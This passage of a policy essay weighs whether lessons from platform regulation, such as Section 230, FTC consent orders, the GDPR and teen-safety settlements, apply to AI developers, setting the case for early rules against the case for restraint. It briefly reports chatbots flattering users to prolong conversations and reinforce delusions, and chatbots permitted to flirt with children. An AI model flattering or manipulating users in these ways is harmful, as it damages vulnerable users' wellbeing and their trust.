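# Do the Lessons of Platform Regulation Apply to Advanced AI Developers?

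## What platform precedents are, and the two questions they raise

Platform regulation is the body of law that governs large consumer technology companies such as Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and Uber. Most of it is recent, because these companies grew for a decade or so under general laws written for other businesses. Rules aimed at them came mostly after the public learned of harm to people's data, to teenagers, and to the drivers and couriers who found work through an app. Governments now have to decide what to do about companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and platforms are one comparison they use. Many people argue that governments should regulate AI early because they regulated platforms late. Others read the same history as a warning against early rules. Some would use aviation or nuclear power as the model instead, and some want governments to fix platform law first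 because its gaps will otherwise carry over to AI.

A platform is a large consumer technology company whose service connects users, sellers or workers. An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models (systems that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject) and offers them to the public or to businesses. A frontier developer trains the most capable models. Google and Meta are both platforms and AI developers. Google runs YouTube and trains the Gemini models, and Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and trains models of its own. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began as AI developers, without a social network or marketplace. Some products also combine the two businesses. In February 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for the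 US Congress, Microsoft announced an AI-powered version of its Bing search engine and Google introduced a chatbot called Bard. Both kinds of company depend on people who are often not their employees. Platforms rely on drivers and couriers, and AI developers rely on data workers, often hired through a contractor, who label data, rate model answers or screen harmful material for AI training.

### Two limits on American rules

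Most of these companies are American, and two features of US law have shaped what anyone there could do about platforms. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from most liability for content their users post. Its main sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, forbids treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps to make unlawful content loses the shield for it. A number of courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful, and the Congressional Research Service illustrates the test with Roommates.com. The Ninth Circuit, the federal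 appeals court for the western states, protected that site for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for the search and email tools it had built to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which suggests that its developer is the content provider. The contrary argument is that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in answer to a user's prompt, much as a search engine assembles its results. No court had settled the point by the end of 2023. Section 230 also leaves room for design claims, which are lawsuits over how a product is built, such as its endless scrolling, rather than the content it shows.

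The First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government, sets the other limit. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted platforms' ability to take down posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated content moderation as protected expression. Commentators disagree about how far that protection goes. Goldman (2024) read the opinion as a "rousing celebration" of free speech online, while Kosseff, who has written a history of Section 230, read it as a continuation of the Court's hands-off approach of nearly three decades. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, argued that the protection covers only choices that enforce a platform's own content rules. *Online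 Safety Regulations Around The World* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Agrawal and Yap, 2025) surveyed 26 laws in 19 jurisdictions and concluded that the First Amendment makes laws about which content platforms must remove unconstitutional in most cases. Britain, Australia and Singapore all have such laws. The First Amendment is probably one reason American cases against platforms so often concern design or deception.

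### What force a precedent has

In the AI debate, a precedent is anything in platform regulation that can guide later rules, such as a court ruling, a statute, a settlement, an enforcement order, or even a failed bill. Lawyers use the word more strictly, for rulings that other courts must follow, and the looser use can make a weak precedent look strong.

A binding court ruling has the most force in later lawsuits because lower courts must follow the precedents of the courts above them, as FindLaw's *The Effect of Supreme Court Rulings and Stare Decisis* explains. But federal appeals courts each cover only a group of states, and they disagree about recommendation algorithms. According to Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits regard recommendations as publishing that Section 230 protects, while the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that some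 of them may be the platform's own conduct. An AI developer sued in Pennsylvania may therefore face different law from one sued in California. A ruling is also binding only on the questions the judges decided. In November 2026, New York's highest court voted 4–3 to uphold the dismissal of claims by survivors of the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting and families of the victims, who said that addictive platforms had helped to radicalise the gunman. According to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026), the majority found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the shooting was a foreseeable result of how Meta, Google, Snap and Reddit had designed their services. The majority did not decide whether Section 230 protected those companies, so the ruling does not settle that question for AI developers.

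Procedural rulings can apply to AI developers more easily than rulings on the merits. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial court's refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 should have ended early. An AI developer denied the same immunity by a federal trial court in California presumably could not appeal immediately either.

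A statute binds every company that meets its definitions, including companies founded after it passed, so those definitions determine whether it applies to AI. A law written around users' posts may not cover chatbots, while one written around services that children are likely to use may. A federal statute can also override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Section 230, for example, expressly bars liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it.

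A settlement binds only its parties. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a consent decree, which is a court-approved settlement, between an employer and one group of employees could not settle the claims of another group who had not joined it. Congress later changed the rule for job-discrimination decrees like the one in that case. When Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion to settle states' claims over teenagers, it made 30 percent of the money conditional on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and paying the same amount between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta would not have needed this condition if the settlement already bound those companies.

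Enforcement orders vary more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can litigate a case to a written decision that a practice is unfair or deceptive. It may then notify other companies of the decision, and any that knowingly engage in the practice face civil penalties of up to $50,120 per violation, a limit the agency adjusts each year for inflation. Consent orders, which companies accept by agreement, do not count for this purpose, and they make up nearly the whole privacy record. Solove and Hartzog (2014) examined 154 of the FTC's privacy complaints and found an accompanying settlement for all but six. These orders are legally contracts, but Solove and Hartzog argue that in practice they work as a kind of common law, because privacy lawyers study each one for signs of what the agency will pursue next. Critics such as Michael Scott had complained that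 the agency seemed to bring its data-security cases at random and that the orders gave companies limited guidance. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, agrees with Solove and Hartzog, arguing that the reforms in FTC settlements shape corporate practice nationwide and so become regulation in fact. An AI developer can therefore learn what the FTC objects to from a consent order against Facebook, but has no legal obligations under that order.

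A failed bill has no legal force, but it shows what legislators wanted and where they disagreed. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Senator Amy Klobuchar's stalled 2021 proposal to remove Section 230 protection for health misinformation. Democrats wanted to change Section 230 so that platforms would moderate more, while Republicans who suspected the companies of liberal bias wanted them to moderate less. CSIS expected rules on content to break up any bipartisan agreement on AI in the same way. The California Assembly has noted a more drastic bipartisan bill, which Congress has not passed, that would end Section 230 over two years.

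### How long the rules took

Proactive (ex ante) regulation imposes duties that apply before anyone has proved harm, such as risk assessment, testing or audits. Reactive (ex post) regulation responds to harm with liability, fines or new rules. Some legal tools do both. A duty of care legally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users, but courts often enforce it only after someone is hurt. The FTC opens a case after it suspects a violation, yet 86 of the 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog studied had twenty-year terms. Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues use "proactive" and "reactive" more narrowly, for whether a platform must search for banned posts itself or may wait for an order or a complaint.

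The usual case for proactive rules on AI starts from the length of time that platforms operated without specific rules.

| | Service opens | Early public evidence of harm | First major binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Facebook, 2004 | 2011: the FTC charges Facebook with deceiving users about privacy | 2018: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes effect |
| Teenagers | Instagram, 2010 | 2017: young people in a British survey rate Instagram the worst app for their mental health | 2020: the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code |
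| Labour | Uber, 2010 | 2013: drivers in California sue over their pay and employment status | 2020: California's AB 5, a law on who counts as an employee, takes effect |

Rules for platforms came fourteen years after launch for data and about ten years after launch for teenagers and labour. These dates involve judgement. A survey of young people's own ratings is weak evidence of harm, and the British code predates the 2021 leak of Meta's internal research, which is another possible starting point. Some relevant laws already existed when the companies started. The EU had a data-protection directive from 1995, the United States had a children's privacy statute from 1998, and minimum-wage law is older than the internet. Laws written with platforms in mind, or the willingness to enforce existing laws against them, came later.

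The wider record is similar. Of the 26 online-safety laws that Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues list, 20 date from 2021 or later, and the oldest, Brazil's, dates from 2014. The list is selective and excludes authoritarian governments, so it shows only when certain democracies acted. It also omits the one important early decision, Section 230, which Congress passed eight years before Facebook opened. That law protected online services, with the stated aim of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

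### Two separate questions

People who talk about learning from platforms may be asking either of two questions. The transfer question is whether a rule or legal theory made for platforms fits AI developers. The timing question is whether experience with platforms justifies regulating before anyone has shown harm. The two are easy to confuse, because someone who thinks governments were slow to deal with Instagram will often want Instagram's rules applied to chatbots immediately.

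Time limits for minors show how the answers can differ. Instagram first offered young users "Take a Break", an optional reminder to close the app. At the 2026 trial, the states accused the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, of praising this feature in public when very few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The settlement instead sets a default two-hour limit that only a parent can lift. Such a rule could well fit a chatbot, since an AI developer can measure a minor's time on it as easily as Instagram can. But a legislator writing the rule in 2012 might easily have required the optional reminder, because the evidence that few teenagers would use it came from offering it to them. The default limit may be a better rule because it came late, although teenagers went without its protection in the meantime.

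A rule can also transfer badly even if its history offers a lesson. A 2021 EU regulation requires services that host users' posts to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The rule transfers badly to a developer whose model writes a fresh answer for each user, but someone could still think that the years before 2021 show the harm of waiting to regulate.

A comparison can be useful even when the fit is poor. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power and their control. Nuclear material is physical and states controlled it from the start, whereas software is easy to copy and private companies lead its development. Hatz found that scholars nonetheless used the analogy for purposes that do not depend on close likeness. Some borrowed concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues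 did when they turned the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Others drew warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw an attempt to make US dominance permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The analogy also widened the range of options scholars could propose. Because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of the atom, Emery-Xu and colleagues can propose something as ambitious for AI without looking naive. Some scholars drew lessons from the differences between the fields, explaining why inspectors who can track uranium would struggle to track code.

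Platform law can be useful in the same ways. The design claim is a concept that lawyers can try on a chatbot. "Take a Break" is a warning about optional safety features. The independent auditor that Meta accepted, who may speak directly to the state attorneys general, is an option that legislators might not have thought to ask for. Hatz accepts that applying a whole rule from one industry to another requires a closer similarity between them than these uses do.

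Her review included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so it shows how people use the analogy but not whether their lessons were sound. Some of the scholars she reviewed were cautious about this themselves. Ord notes that history offers no counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that there is only one case to study. The timing question has the same problem, because nobody can observe a world in which Congress regulated Facebook in 2006. The nearest substitute is to compare jurisdictions that regulated at different times, but most of their online-safety laws are about five years old or younger, so there is not yet much to compare.

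## The case for acting early because regulators were late with social media

Politicians were making this argument within six months of ChatGPT's release. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, members of both parties agreed that Congress had to act quickly on AI and avoid the mistakes it had made with social media, according to *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023). Carlton and Neikrie both worked for groups that campaign for social media reform. In August 2025, attorneys general from 44 US jurisdictions wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies after learning that Meta's internal policies had let its chatbots flirt with children. They blamed social media's harm to children partly on government watchdogs who "did not do their job fast enough" (NAAG, 2025).

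People who draw this lesson favor different kinds of regulation. The attorneys general promised to use their existing powers against companies that "knowingly harm kids", which is reactive regulation done faster. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, said that society "had it all backwards" when it released social media first and looked for harm afterwards, according to Education Week's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Kids* (2026). Her view implies proactive regulation, as do the longer versions of the argument. The US government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an accord with President Trump that consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on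 preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Five attributes of social media

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, wrote one of the best-known versions of this argument, *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), for MIT Technology Review. They argued that five attributes of social media (advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation) had harmed society, and that AI shares all five.

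In Sanders and Schneier's account, these attributes reinforce one another. Advertising became the web's main business model partly by accident, because early websites had no easy way to take small payments. Platforms that rely on advertising earn more when people stay longer, so they prioritized whatever held attention, which was often outrage. Advertisers also pay for precise targeting, so platforms collected as much information about people as they could. Sanders and Schneier cite a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies track each Facebook user's web activity on Facebook's behalf. Users then found it hard to leave, because their friends and saved photos and posts were on the platform. A few companies became dominant, took more from their users and business customers, and spent some of their wealth on blocking legislation.

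Sanders and Schneier expected AI to follow the same path as social media. Companies would face pressure to put advertisements into conversations, where users would struggle to tell a good recommendation from a paid one. Users would have to share almost everything about themselves with a personal assistant, and would then be reluctant to start again with a rival. Chatbots would produce unlimited falsehoods and fake personas. OpenAI, valued at about $90 billion within a year of ChatGPT's launch, might become another Meta, with several times the reach of its competitors.

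These predictions have held up unevenly. Advertising has arrived in ChatGPT, as described below. The prediction about virality fits chatbots least well, because an answer usually goes to one person and spreads only if someone posts it elsewhere. But AI and social media are becoming more closely linked. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 17 of 40 social media platforms now offer their own AI tools. The evidence on monopoly is mixed. A survey in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) found that 80 percent of people who use AI tools had tried ChatGPT at least once, against 48 percent for Google's Gemini and 30 percent for Microsoft's Copilot. ChatGPT has a clear lead but not the dominance that Sanders and Schneier feared, and having tried a product once is weak evidence of regular use. ChatGPT's closest rivals in the survey also belong to two of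 the giant companies that Sanders and Schneier were worried about.

Their remedies included limits on which products may use AI, disclosure of training data and of new models still in development, and civil penalties for violations. They put most weight on antitrust law and rules letting users move their data between services, and they also proposed publicly owned AI. Few of these ideas copy rules the United States had already applied to platforms, since in their view it had left social media largely unregulated. Their essay therefore mostly addresses the timing question and only briefly touches on the transfer question.

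A follow-up, Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, sets out who would have to act:

- Courts and federal agencies can hold AI to rules that already govern people. The Federal Election Commission, for example, concluded that a candidate who fakes an opponent with AI commits the same fraud as one who hires an impersonator.
- Congress can pass a privacy law that also gives people the right to take their personal data from one AI service to another.
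- States can tax AI companies to pay for job training, schools and health services. Maryland already taxes digital advertising.
- Users can choose public or non-profit models, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

Sanders and Schneier say that all these choices were open almost 20 years ago, when social media was becoming mainstream, and that the country avoided the debate. In 2024 they were hopeful because "this time, we know it's all coming", yet they also describe a Congress that learned of scandal after scandal and still passed no comprehensive privacy law. If money and lobbying stopped Congress, knowing what is coming will not be enough. The better reason to hurry is that companies are easier to regulate before they grow rich. For AI that moment may have partly passed, because Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the richest companies in the world before ChatGPT existed.

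### How alike the technologies are

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies more systematically, setting out their affordances, or what each lets people do, and looking for both similarities and differences. Appel notes that AI companies face accusations of political bias similar to those against social media companies, but have relied more on subscriptions, while social media companies have relied more on advertising. She treats the differences as ones of degree, which matters for her argument because regulators can adjust an existing remedy when a new product has more or less of the same feature.

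Personal information is a fair example of a difference in degree. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that a social network infers that someone owns a dog from the pictures they look at, whereas people tell a chatbot directly about their preferences, illnesses and secrets. Both companies end up with a profile of the user, and the AI company's may be more intimate. Authorship is harder to describe as a difference in degree. A reader may suffer the same harm from a user's post as from a chatbot's answer, but in a US court, who wrote the text could decide whether Section 230 applies.

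Her paper is mainly about content moderation, or deciding what a service will show, label or refuse. The conference version, Appel (2025), recommends transparency, oversight boards, researcher access and public input to counter bias and the perception of bias. It also recommends attention to young people's wellbeing and to elections, more social science research, and a more global outlook. The paper gives good support for applying lessons from platforms to chatbots that give slanted or harmful answers. Its support is much weaker when the worry is that a model will help with a cyberattack or escape human control, because content rules for social networks were not designed to solve problems of that kind.

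People who accept the comparison with social media may also disagree about the remedy. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2024) also adapts ideas from social media, including liability shields, but considers the risk-based approach of current AI laws inadequate for the aims of media regulation.

### Audits, privacy and incentives

Belli helped to found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and draws on that experience. His first concern is who checks AI companies' claims. The companies run their own safety tests, choose the method and decide what counts as harmful behaviour. He thinks the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, rely mainly on these self-assessments, much as outside research on platforms relied on access that companies could and did withdraw. Chatbots are even harder for outsiders to study, because anyone can collect public posts from a social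 network but only the user and the company can see a chat. Belli's model is European food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take samples to check.

Belli argues that strong privacy rules arrived only after companies had built their businesses on personal data. On incentives, he compares the "rabbit holes" of recommendation algorithms, which could lead someone from fitness videos to material on eating disorders, with chatbots that prolong conversations and flatter their users. Such flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can reinforce a user's delusions. Belli points to extreme cases, including suicides, but these cannot show how common the problem is.

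He also stresses the speed of adoption. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, while Facebook took almost five years. A regulatory delay as long as the one with social media would therefore expose many more people to an unregulated product. But fast adoption also leaves legislators less time to learn what the product does, so it can support caution about early rules.

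### Early choices and the evidence dilemma

Delay does more harm if early decisions are hard to reverse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that they often are, and that safety should therefore be built into early designs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Appel helped write the report, so it and her paper are not wholly independent support for the argument.

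Their evidence comes from internet security rather than from platforms. The internet's designers built its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the network, released a program that spread beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers did not reform the underlying design, and the weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial.

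The history of internet protocols is good evidence that technical choices persist. It less clearly supports early regulation, because the US Department of Defense built the internet and still paid too little attention to security. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can test frontier AI in isolation and have more control over how they release it. A company can replace a model on its own servers far more easily than the world can replace an internet protocol, although users may resist. Belli notes that in 2025 OpenAI temporarily brought back a retired model after some users felt betrayed by the tone of its successor.

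Bommasani and colleagues take the phrase "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared or make prevention impossible. The newer *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the risk of acting early somewhat differently, as "entrenching ineffective interventions". Laws can be as hard to undo as technical designs. Section 230 has lasted 30 years, and many people who want early AI rules regard it as a mistake.

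The California report proposes starting with duties that produce evidence. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would have legal protection, and a reporting system would collect accounts of harm after release. These duties apply before harm appears, but they do relatively little damage if it never does. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that evidence includes sound prediction, since we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. But physicists agree about nuclear explosions, while the report acknowledges that some experts expect societal-scale harm from AI within months and others think it is decades away.

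### Developers who accept the lesson

Some AI developers say they have learned from social media too. In June 2026 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Bloomberg it was "absolutely possible" that AI would face restrictions like those some countries have placed on social media. According to Mint, she said "we're really lucky that we're second", given what social media companies had gone through over child welfare, mental health and elections. She drew largely a lesson of self-restraint, and Bloomberg's summary of the interview described an industry trying "to self-regulate early". Belli thinks self-regulation failed at the platforms. Daniela Amodei's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that month and asked for government power to block dangerous models, but he thought the best analogy was cars, airplanes and drugs.

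AI companies have moved faster than social media companies on at least one measure. OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers in August 2026, less than four years after launching ChatGPT, while Instagram took fourteen years. Education Week suggests that scrutiny of social media may have led AI companies to act sooner. If so, AI developers are already responding to the late action against platforms, and some of the benefit of proactive rules may come without the rules themselves.

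### The argument in steps

Its supporters rarely set out every step, but the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Social media platforms did serious harm to privacy, to children and to public debate.
2. Much of that harm came from how the companies made money and kept their users.
3. AI developers have similar incentives, or are acquiring them.
4. Earlier rules would have prevented much of the harm. **This premise carries the most weight.**
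5. Rules become harder to pass, and less effective, once companies are large and people depend on their products.
6. Governments already know enough to choose duties that would reduce harm from AI.

Advocates of early action conclude that governments should impose duties on AI developers now, before anyone has proved comparable harm. Without the claim that earlier rules would have worked, the history shows only that platforms did harm and that regulation came late, not that the delay caused the harm.

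### Do AI companies sell subscriptions or attention?

A common objection is that AI developers have different incentives from social media platforms. They sell subscriptions and business services, so they profit when a product is useful, and every extra conversation adds to their computing costs. They therefore have no obvious reason to keep a teenager talking late into the night.

The objection was stronger before 2026. Altman had once disliked the idea of ads in ChatGPT and warned of a dystopian future in which the chatbot told people what to buy. But only about five percent of users paid for the service, according to an early 2025 estimate in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads for users of the free version and of Go, an $8-a-month subscription. By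 the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October they reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. PYMNTS, citing Fortune, reported expected ad revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026, a level Google's advertising business took about four years to reach.

ChatGPT's ad targeting has also become more like a social media platform's. The first tests matched ads to the current conversation. By August the system could also use a person's wider ChatGPT activity, depending on their country and settings (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). As on Facebook, advertisers can target chosen audiences and measure what people do after seeing an ad.

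OpenAI has made commitments that the early social networks did not. It says that advertisements never influence ChatGPT's answers, that it does not sell users' data to advertisers and that it does not optimise for time spent. In its first tests, it also kept advertisements away from accounts it believed belonged to minors and from topics such as health and politics. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the advertising, thought the first version would probably follow these principles. In *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, a New York Times essay of February 2026, she worried that later versions would not. Facebook had once promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, but it dropped the votes as its advertising business grew. The undisclosed paid recommendations that Sanders and Schneier feared remain a prediction so far.

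Hitzig also pointed to reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase its number of daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. If those reports are right, the pressure to hold attention came before the advertising, and subscription businesses can face it too, because daily users are less likely to cancel. This supports the reply to the objection but weakens the claim that advertising is the root cause of the problem.

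The analogy with advertising-funded platforms applies to only part of the industry. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no advertisements, and Anthropic says it will never put them in Claude. A developer that mainly sells its models to businesses has little in common with Instagram. The analogy is a good reason to regulate free consumer chatbots early, but it does little to justify applying the same rules to every company that trains a model.

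### Would earlier rules have prevented the harm?

The argument depends most on the premise that regulating social media earlier would have worked better, but this premise has the least evidence. Sanders and Schneier call the failure to regulate social media "the biggest mistake we made", but they do not compare it with a place that regulated early. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who used to work on safety at TikTok, gives a more practical reason to believe the premise. She argues that adding safety after launch costs far more and works less well than designing it in, and that laws written in a crisis tend to be crude, citing NetzDG, a German law on illegal online speech. She offers no cost figures, and a rule written before anyone has seen the product in use can also be crude.

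Europe's experience with the GDPR counts against the premise. The law has applied since 2018, yet Belli concedes that the surveillance-based advertising it might have weakened is "still going strong". He thinks the law came too late, after the business model was established. It is equally possible that the law or its enforcement was too weak, in which case passing it in 2005 would not have helped much. The EU's 1995 data protection directive did not stop tracking for advertising from growing there, but it predated social networks, so this is not a clean test. Few clean tests exist, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes this reading of the history.

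The premise is easier to defend in a more modest form: early rules might not have prevented the harm, but a duty to measure and disclose it could have brought it to light sooner. The public learned of Meta's internal research on teenagers only through a leak in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues describe a worse case, in which tobacco companies confirmed privately that smoking was harmful while telling the public that the science was uncertain. A disclosure duty does not require legislators to guess in advance which harm will matter, so most doubts about what anyone could have known in 2006 do not undermine it. But this argument justifies much less than many supporters of early regulation want, since a government that can only require developers to disclose their findings cannot make them change a product or delay its release.

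## The case for restraint drawn from the same history

People who argue for restraint agree with advocates of early action that the United States left social media largely alone for two decades. They dispute that rules written in those years would have helped, and some credit the absence of rules with creating the world's most successful internet companies. They argue that governments should usually wait until someone can show harm, and then try existing law first.

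### ITIF's objections

In January 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) responded to politicians who wanted to regulate AI early because of social media. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* begins by questioning the assumption that earlier rules would have produced a better online world, because people disagree about what a better one would be. Some want platforms to remove more harmful content and others want them to remove less. A ban on targeted advertising would protect privacy, but users might have to pay for services that are now free. Keeping children off social media would protect some of them but cut others off from friends and communities.

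People who share a goal also disagree about how to reach it. Congress has tried for years to pass a national privacy law, but its members cannot agree on whether individuals should be able to sue, whether the law should preempt state laws, or whether companies need consent before they collect data or only have to stop if a user objects.

Laws that do pass can cause harm. ITIF mentions measures against online sex trafficking that can put sex workers in danger, and schemes to save local journalism that can reduce access to quality news. The last objection is that lawmakers cannot foresee a technology's effects. MySpace reached a million monthly users in 2004, Facebook reached a billion in 2012, and more than half the world used social media by 2024. Legislators cannot agree on rules even after this experience, so they could hardly have agreed 20 years ago. ITIF thinks it is just as impossible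 to predict how AI will have changed society in 20 years, and warns that premature rules would cause the United States to lose ground to China.

The disagreements about goals and methods are real, but two decades of experience have not resolved them. They are reasons to expect trouble whenever Congress legislates, but they do not show that waiting helps. The privacy example counts against waiting, because ITIF itself says that Congress should have passed a national law years ago. The sex trafficking example probably refers to FOSTA, which narrowed Section 230 in 2018, 22 years after Section 230 became law. It shows that rules can misfire, but not that early rules are more likely to.

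The objection about foresight is harder to answer. Nobody in 2004 could have written a sensible rule about endless scrolling on smartphones. But Congress did pass a children's online privacy law in 1998, six years before Facebook opened, and it applied to services its drafters had never imagined. It protects only children under 13, however, so although the law lasted, it left out the teenagers at the centre of the later lawsuits.

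ITIF accepts that regulation should address specific harms that the market handles badly, and that AI may cause some of these. It wants the government to identify those harms before it legislates.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), a paper for the free-market R Street Institute, goes further and treats the internet as a success that the United States should repeat. Thierer contrasts two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, a developer has to show that a new technology is safe before releasing it, which he compares to treating inventors as guilty until proven innocent. Under "permissionless innovation", people may release new products without asking anyone, and the government steps in if someone shows that a product does harm. He accepts that AI will need some safeguards, and would rely on industry standards, product recalls,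 consumer-protection law and the courts.

His main evidence is a contrast between two periods of American communications policy. For most of the twentieth century, federal and state governments decided who could run a broadcaster or telephone company, and often what it could charge. In the 1950s, Federal Communications Commission (FCC) policies helped stop DuMont from becoming the fourth national television network, and viewers waited about 30 years for Fox to become one. At an FCC hearing in 1959, officials laughed at an economist who proposed auctioning the radio spectrum, but the agency adopted auctions in the 1990s. Computing had no such regulator, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could sell new machines and programs without a licence.

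In the 1990s the government extended that freedom to the internet. The Clinton administration opened the network to commercial use, Congress passed Section 230, and in July 1997 the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. This was a statement of policy rather than a statute. It had five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and the internet should develop as a market rather than a regulated industry.
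2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments have to act, they should aim for a simple, predictable and minimal legal environment.
4. Governments should respect the internet's decentralised character.
5. The legal rules for online trade should be consistent across the world.

Ira Magaziner, who helped write the framework, said in 1999 that any policy tied to a particular technology would be out of date before it passed. R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* credits this approach with America's lead, noting that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American. For AI, the paper proposes putting the burden of proof on anyone who opposes a new system, rejecting licences and new AI agencies, and having Congress preempt conflicting state laws.

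The examples from broadcasting are good evidence against licences for AI models, because a licensing body can keep new competitors out. They are less relevant to a duty to publish safety tests or report accidents, because neither requirement would have kept DuMont off the air.

Section 230 is a bigger difficulty for Thierer's argument. He calls it the "lynchpin" of the growth of digital platforms, so by his own account one of the most successful technology laws in American history was an early statute about a particular technology. He can consistently support early laws that free companies and oppose early laws that burden them, but it is harder for him to argue that legislators know too little to write a good early law.

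The restraint in the 1997 framework also depended on forecasts. President Clinton was right that online commerce would soon be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Magaziner was wrong that the internet would make censorship "effectively impossible", as the R Street Institute acknowledges. The economic success of restraint does not settle whether it was good for teenagers or for privacy.

### Regulation and Europe's technology sector

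Supporters of light regulation usually argue that it caused America's success by pointing to Europe, which regulated more and has far fewer large technology companies. Vice President JD Vance made this comparison in early 2025 when he told an international AI summit that the EU was late to the race, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Some legal scholars agree. Anupam Chander has argued that weak privacy rules and limited liability let American internet companies flourish. Tal Zarsky wrote that we might not have had Facebook, Gmail or Amazon if the whole world had followed the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

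Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap is large. European companies make up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies make up 73 percent. But Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, attributes the gap mainly to four other causes:

- Europe's digital market is fragmented, so a company that succeeds in one country cannot easily expand to the rest.
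- Its capital markets are less developed, and startups depend on bank loans where American ones would raise venture capital.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure, which discourages people from taking risks.
- It has no active policy for attracting skilled immigrants.

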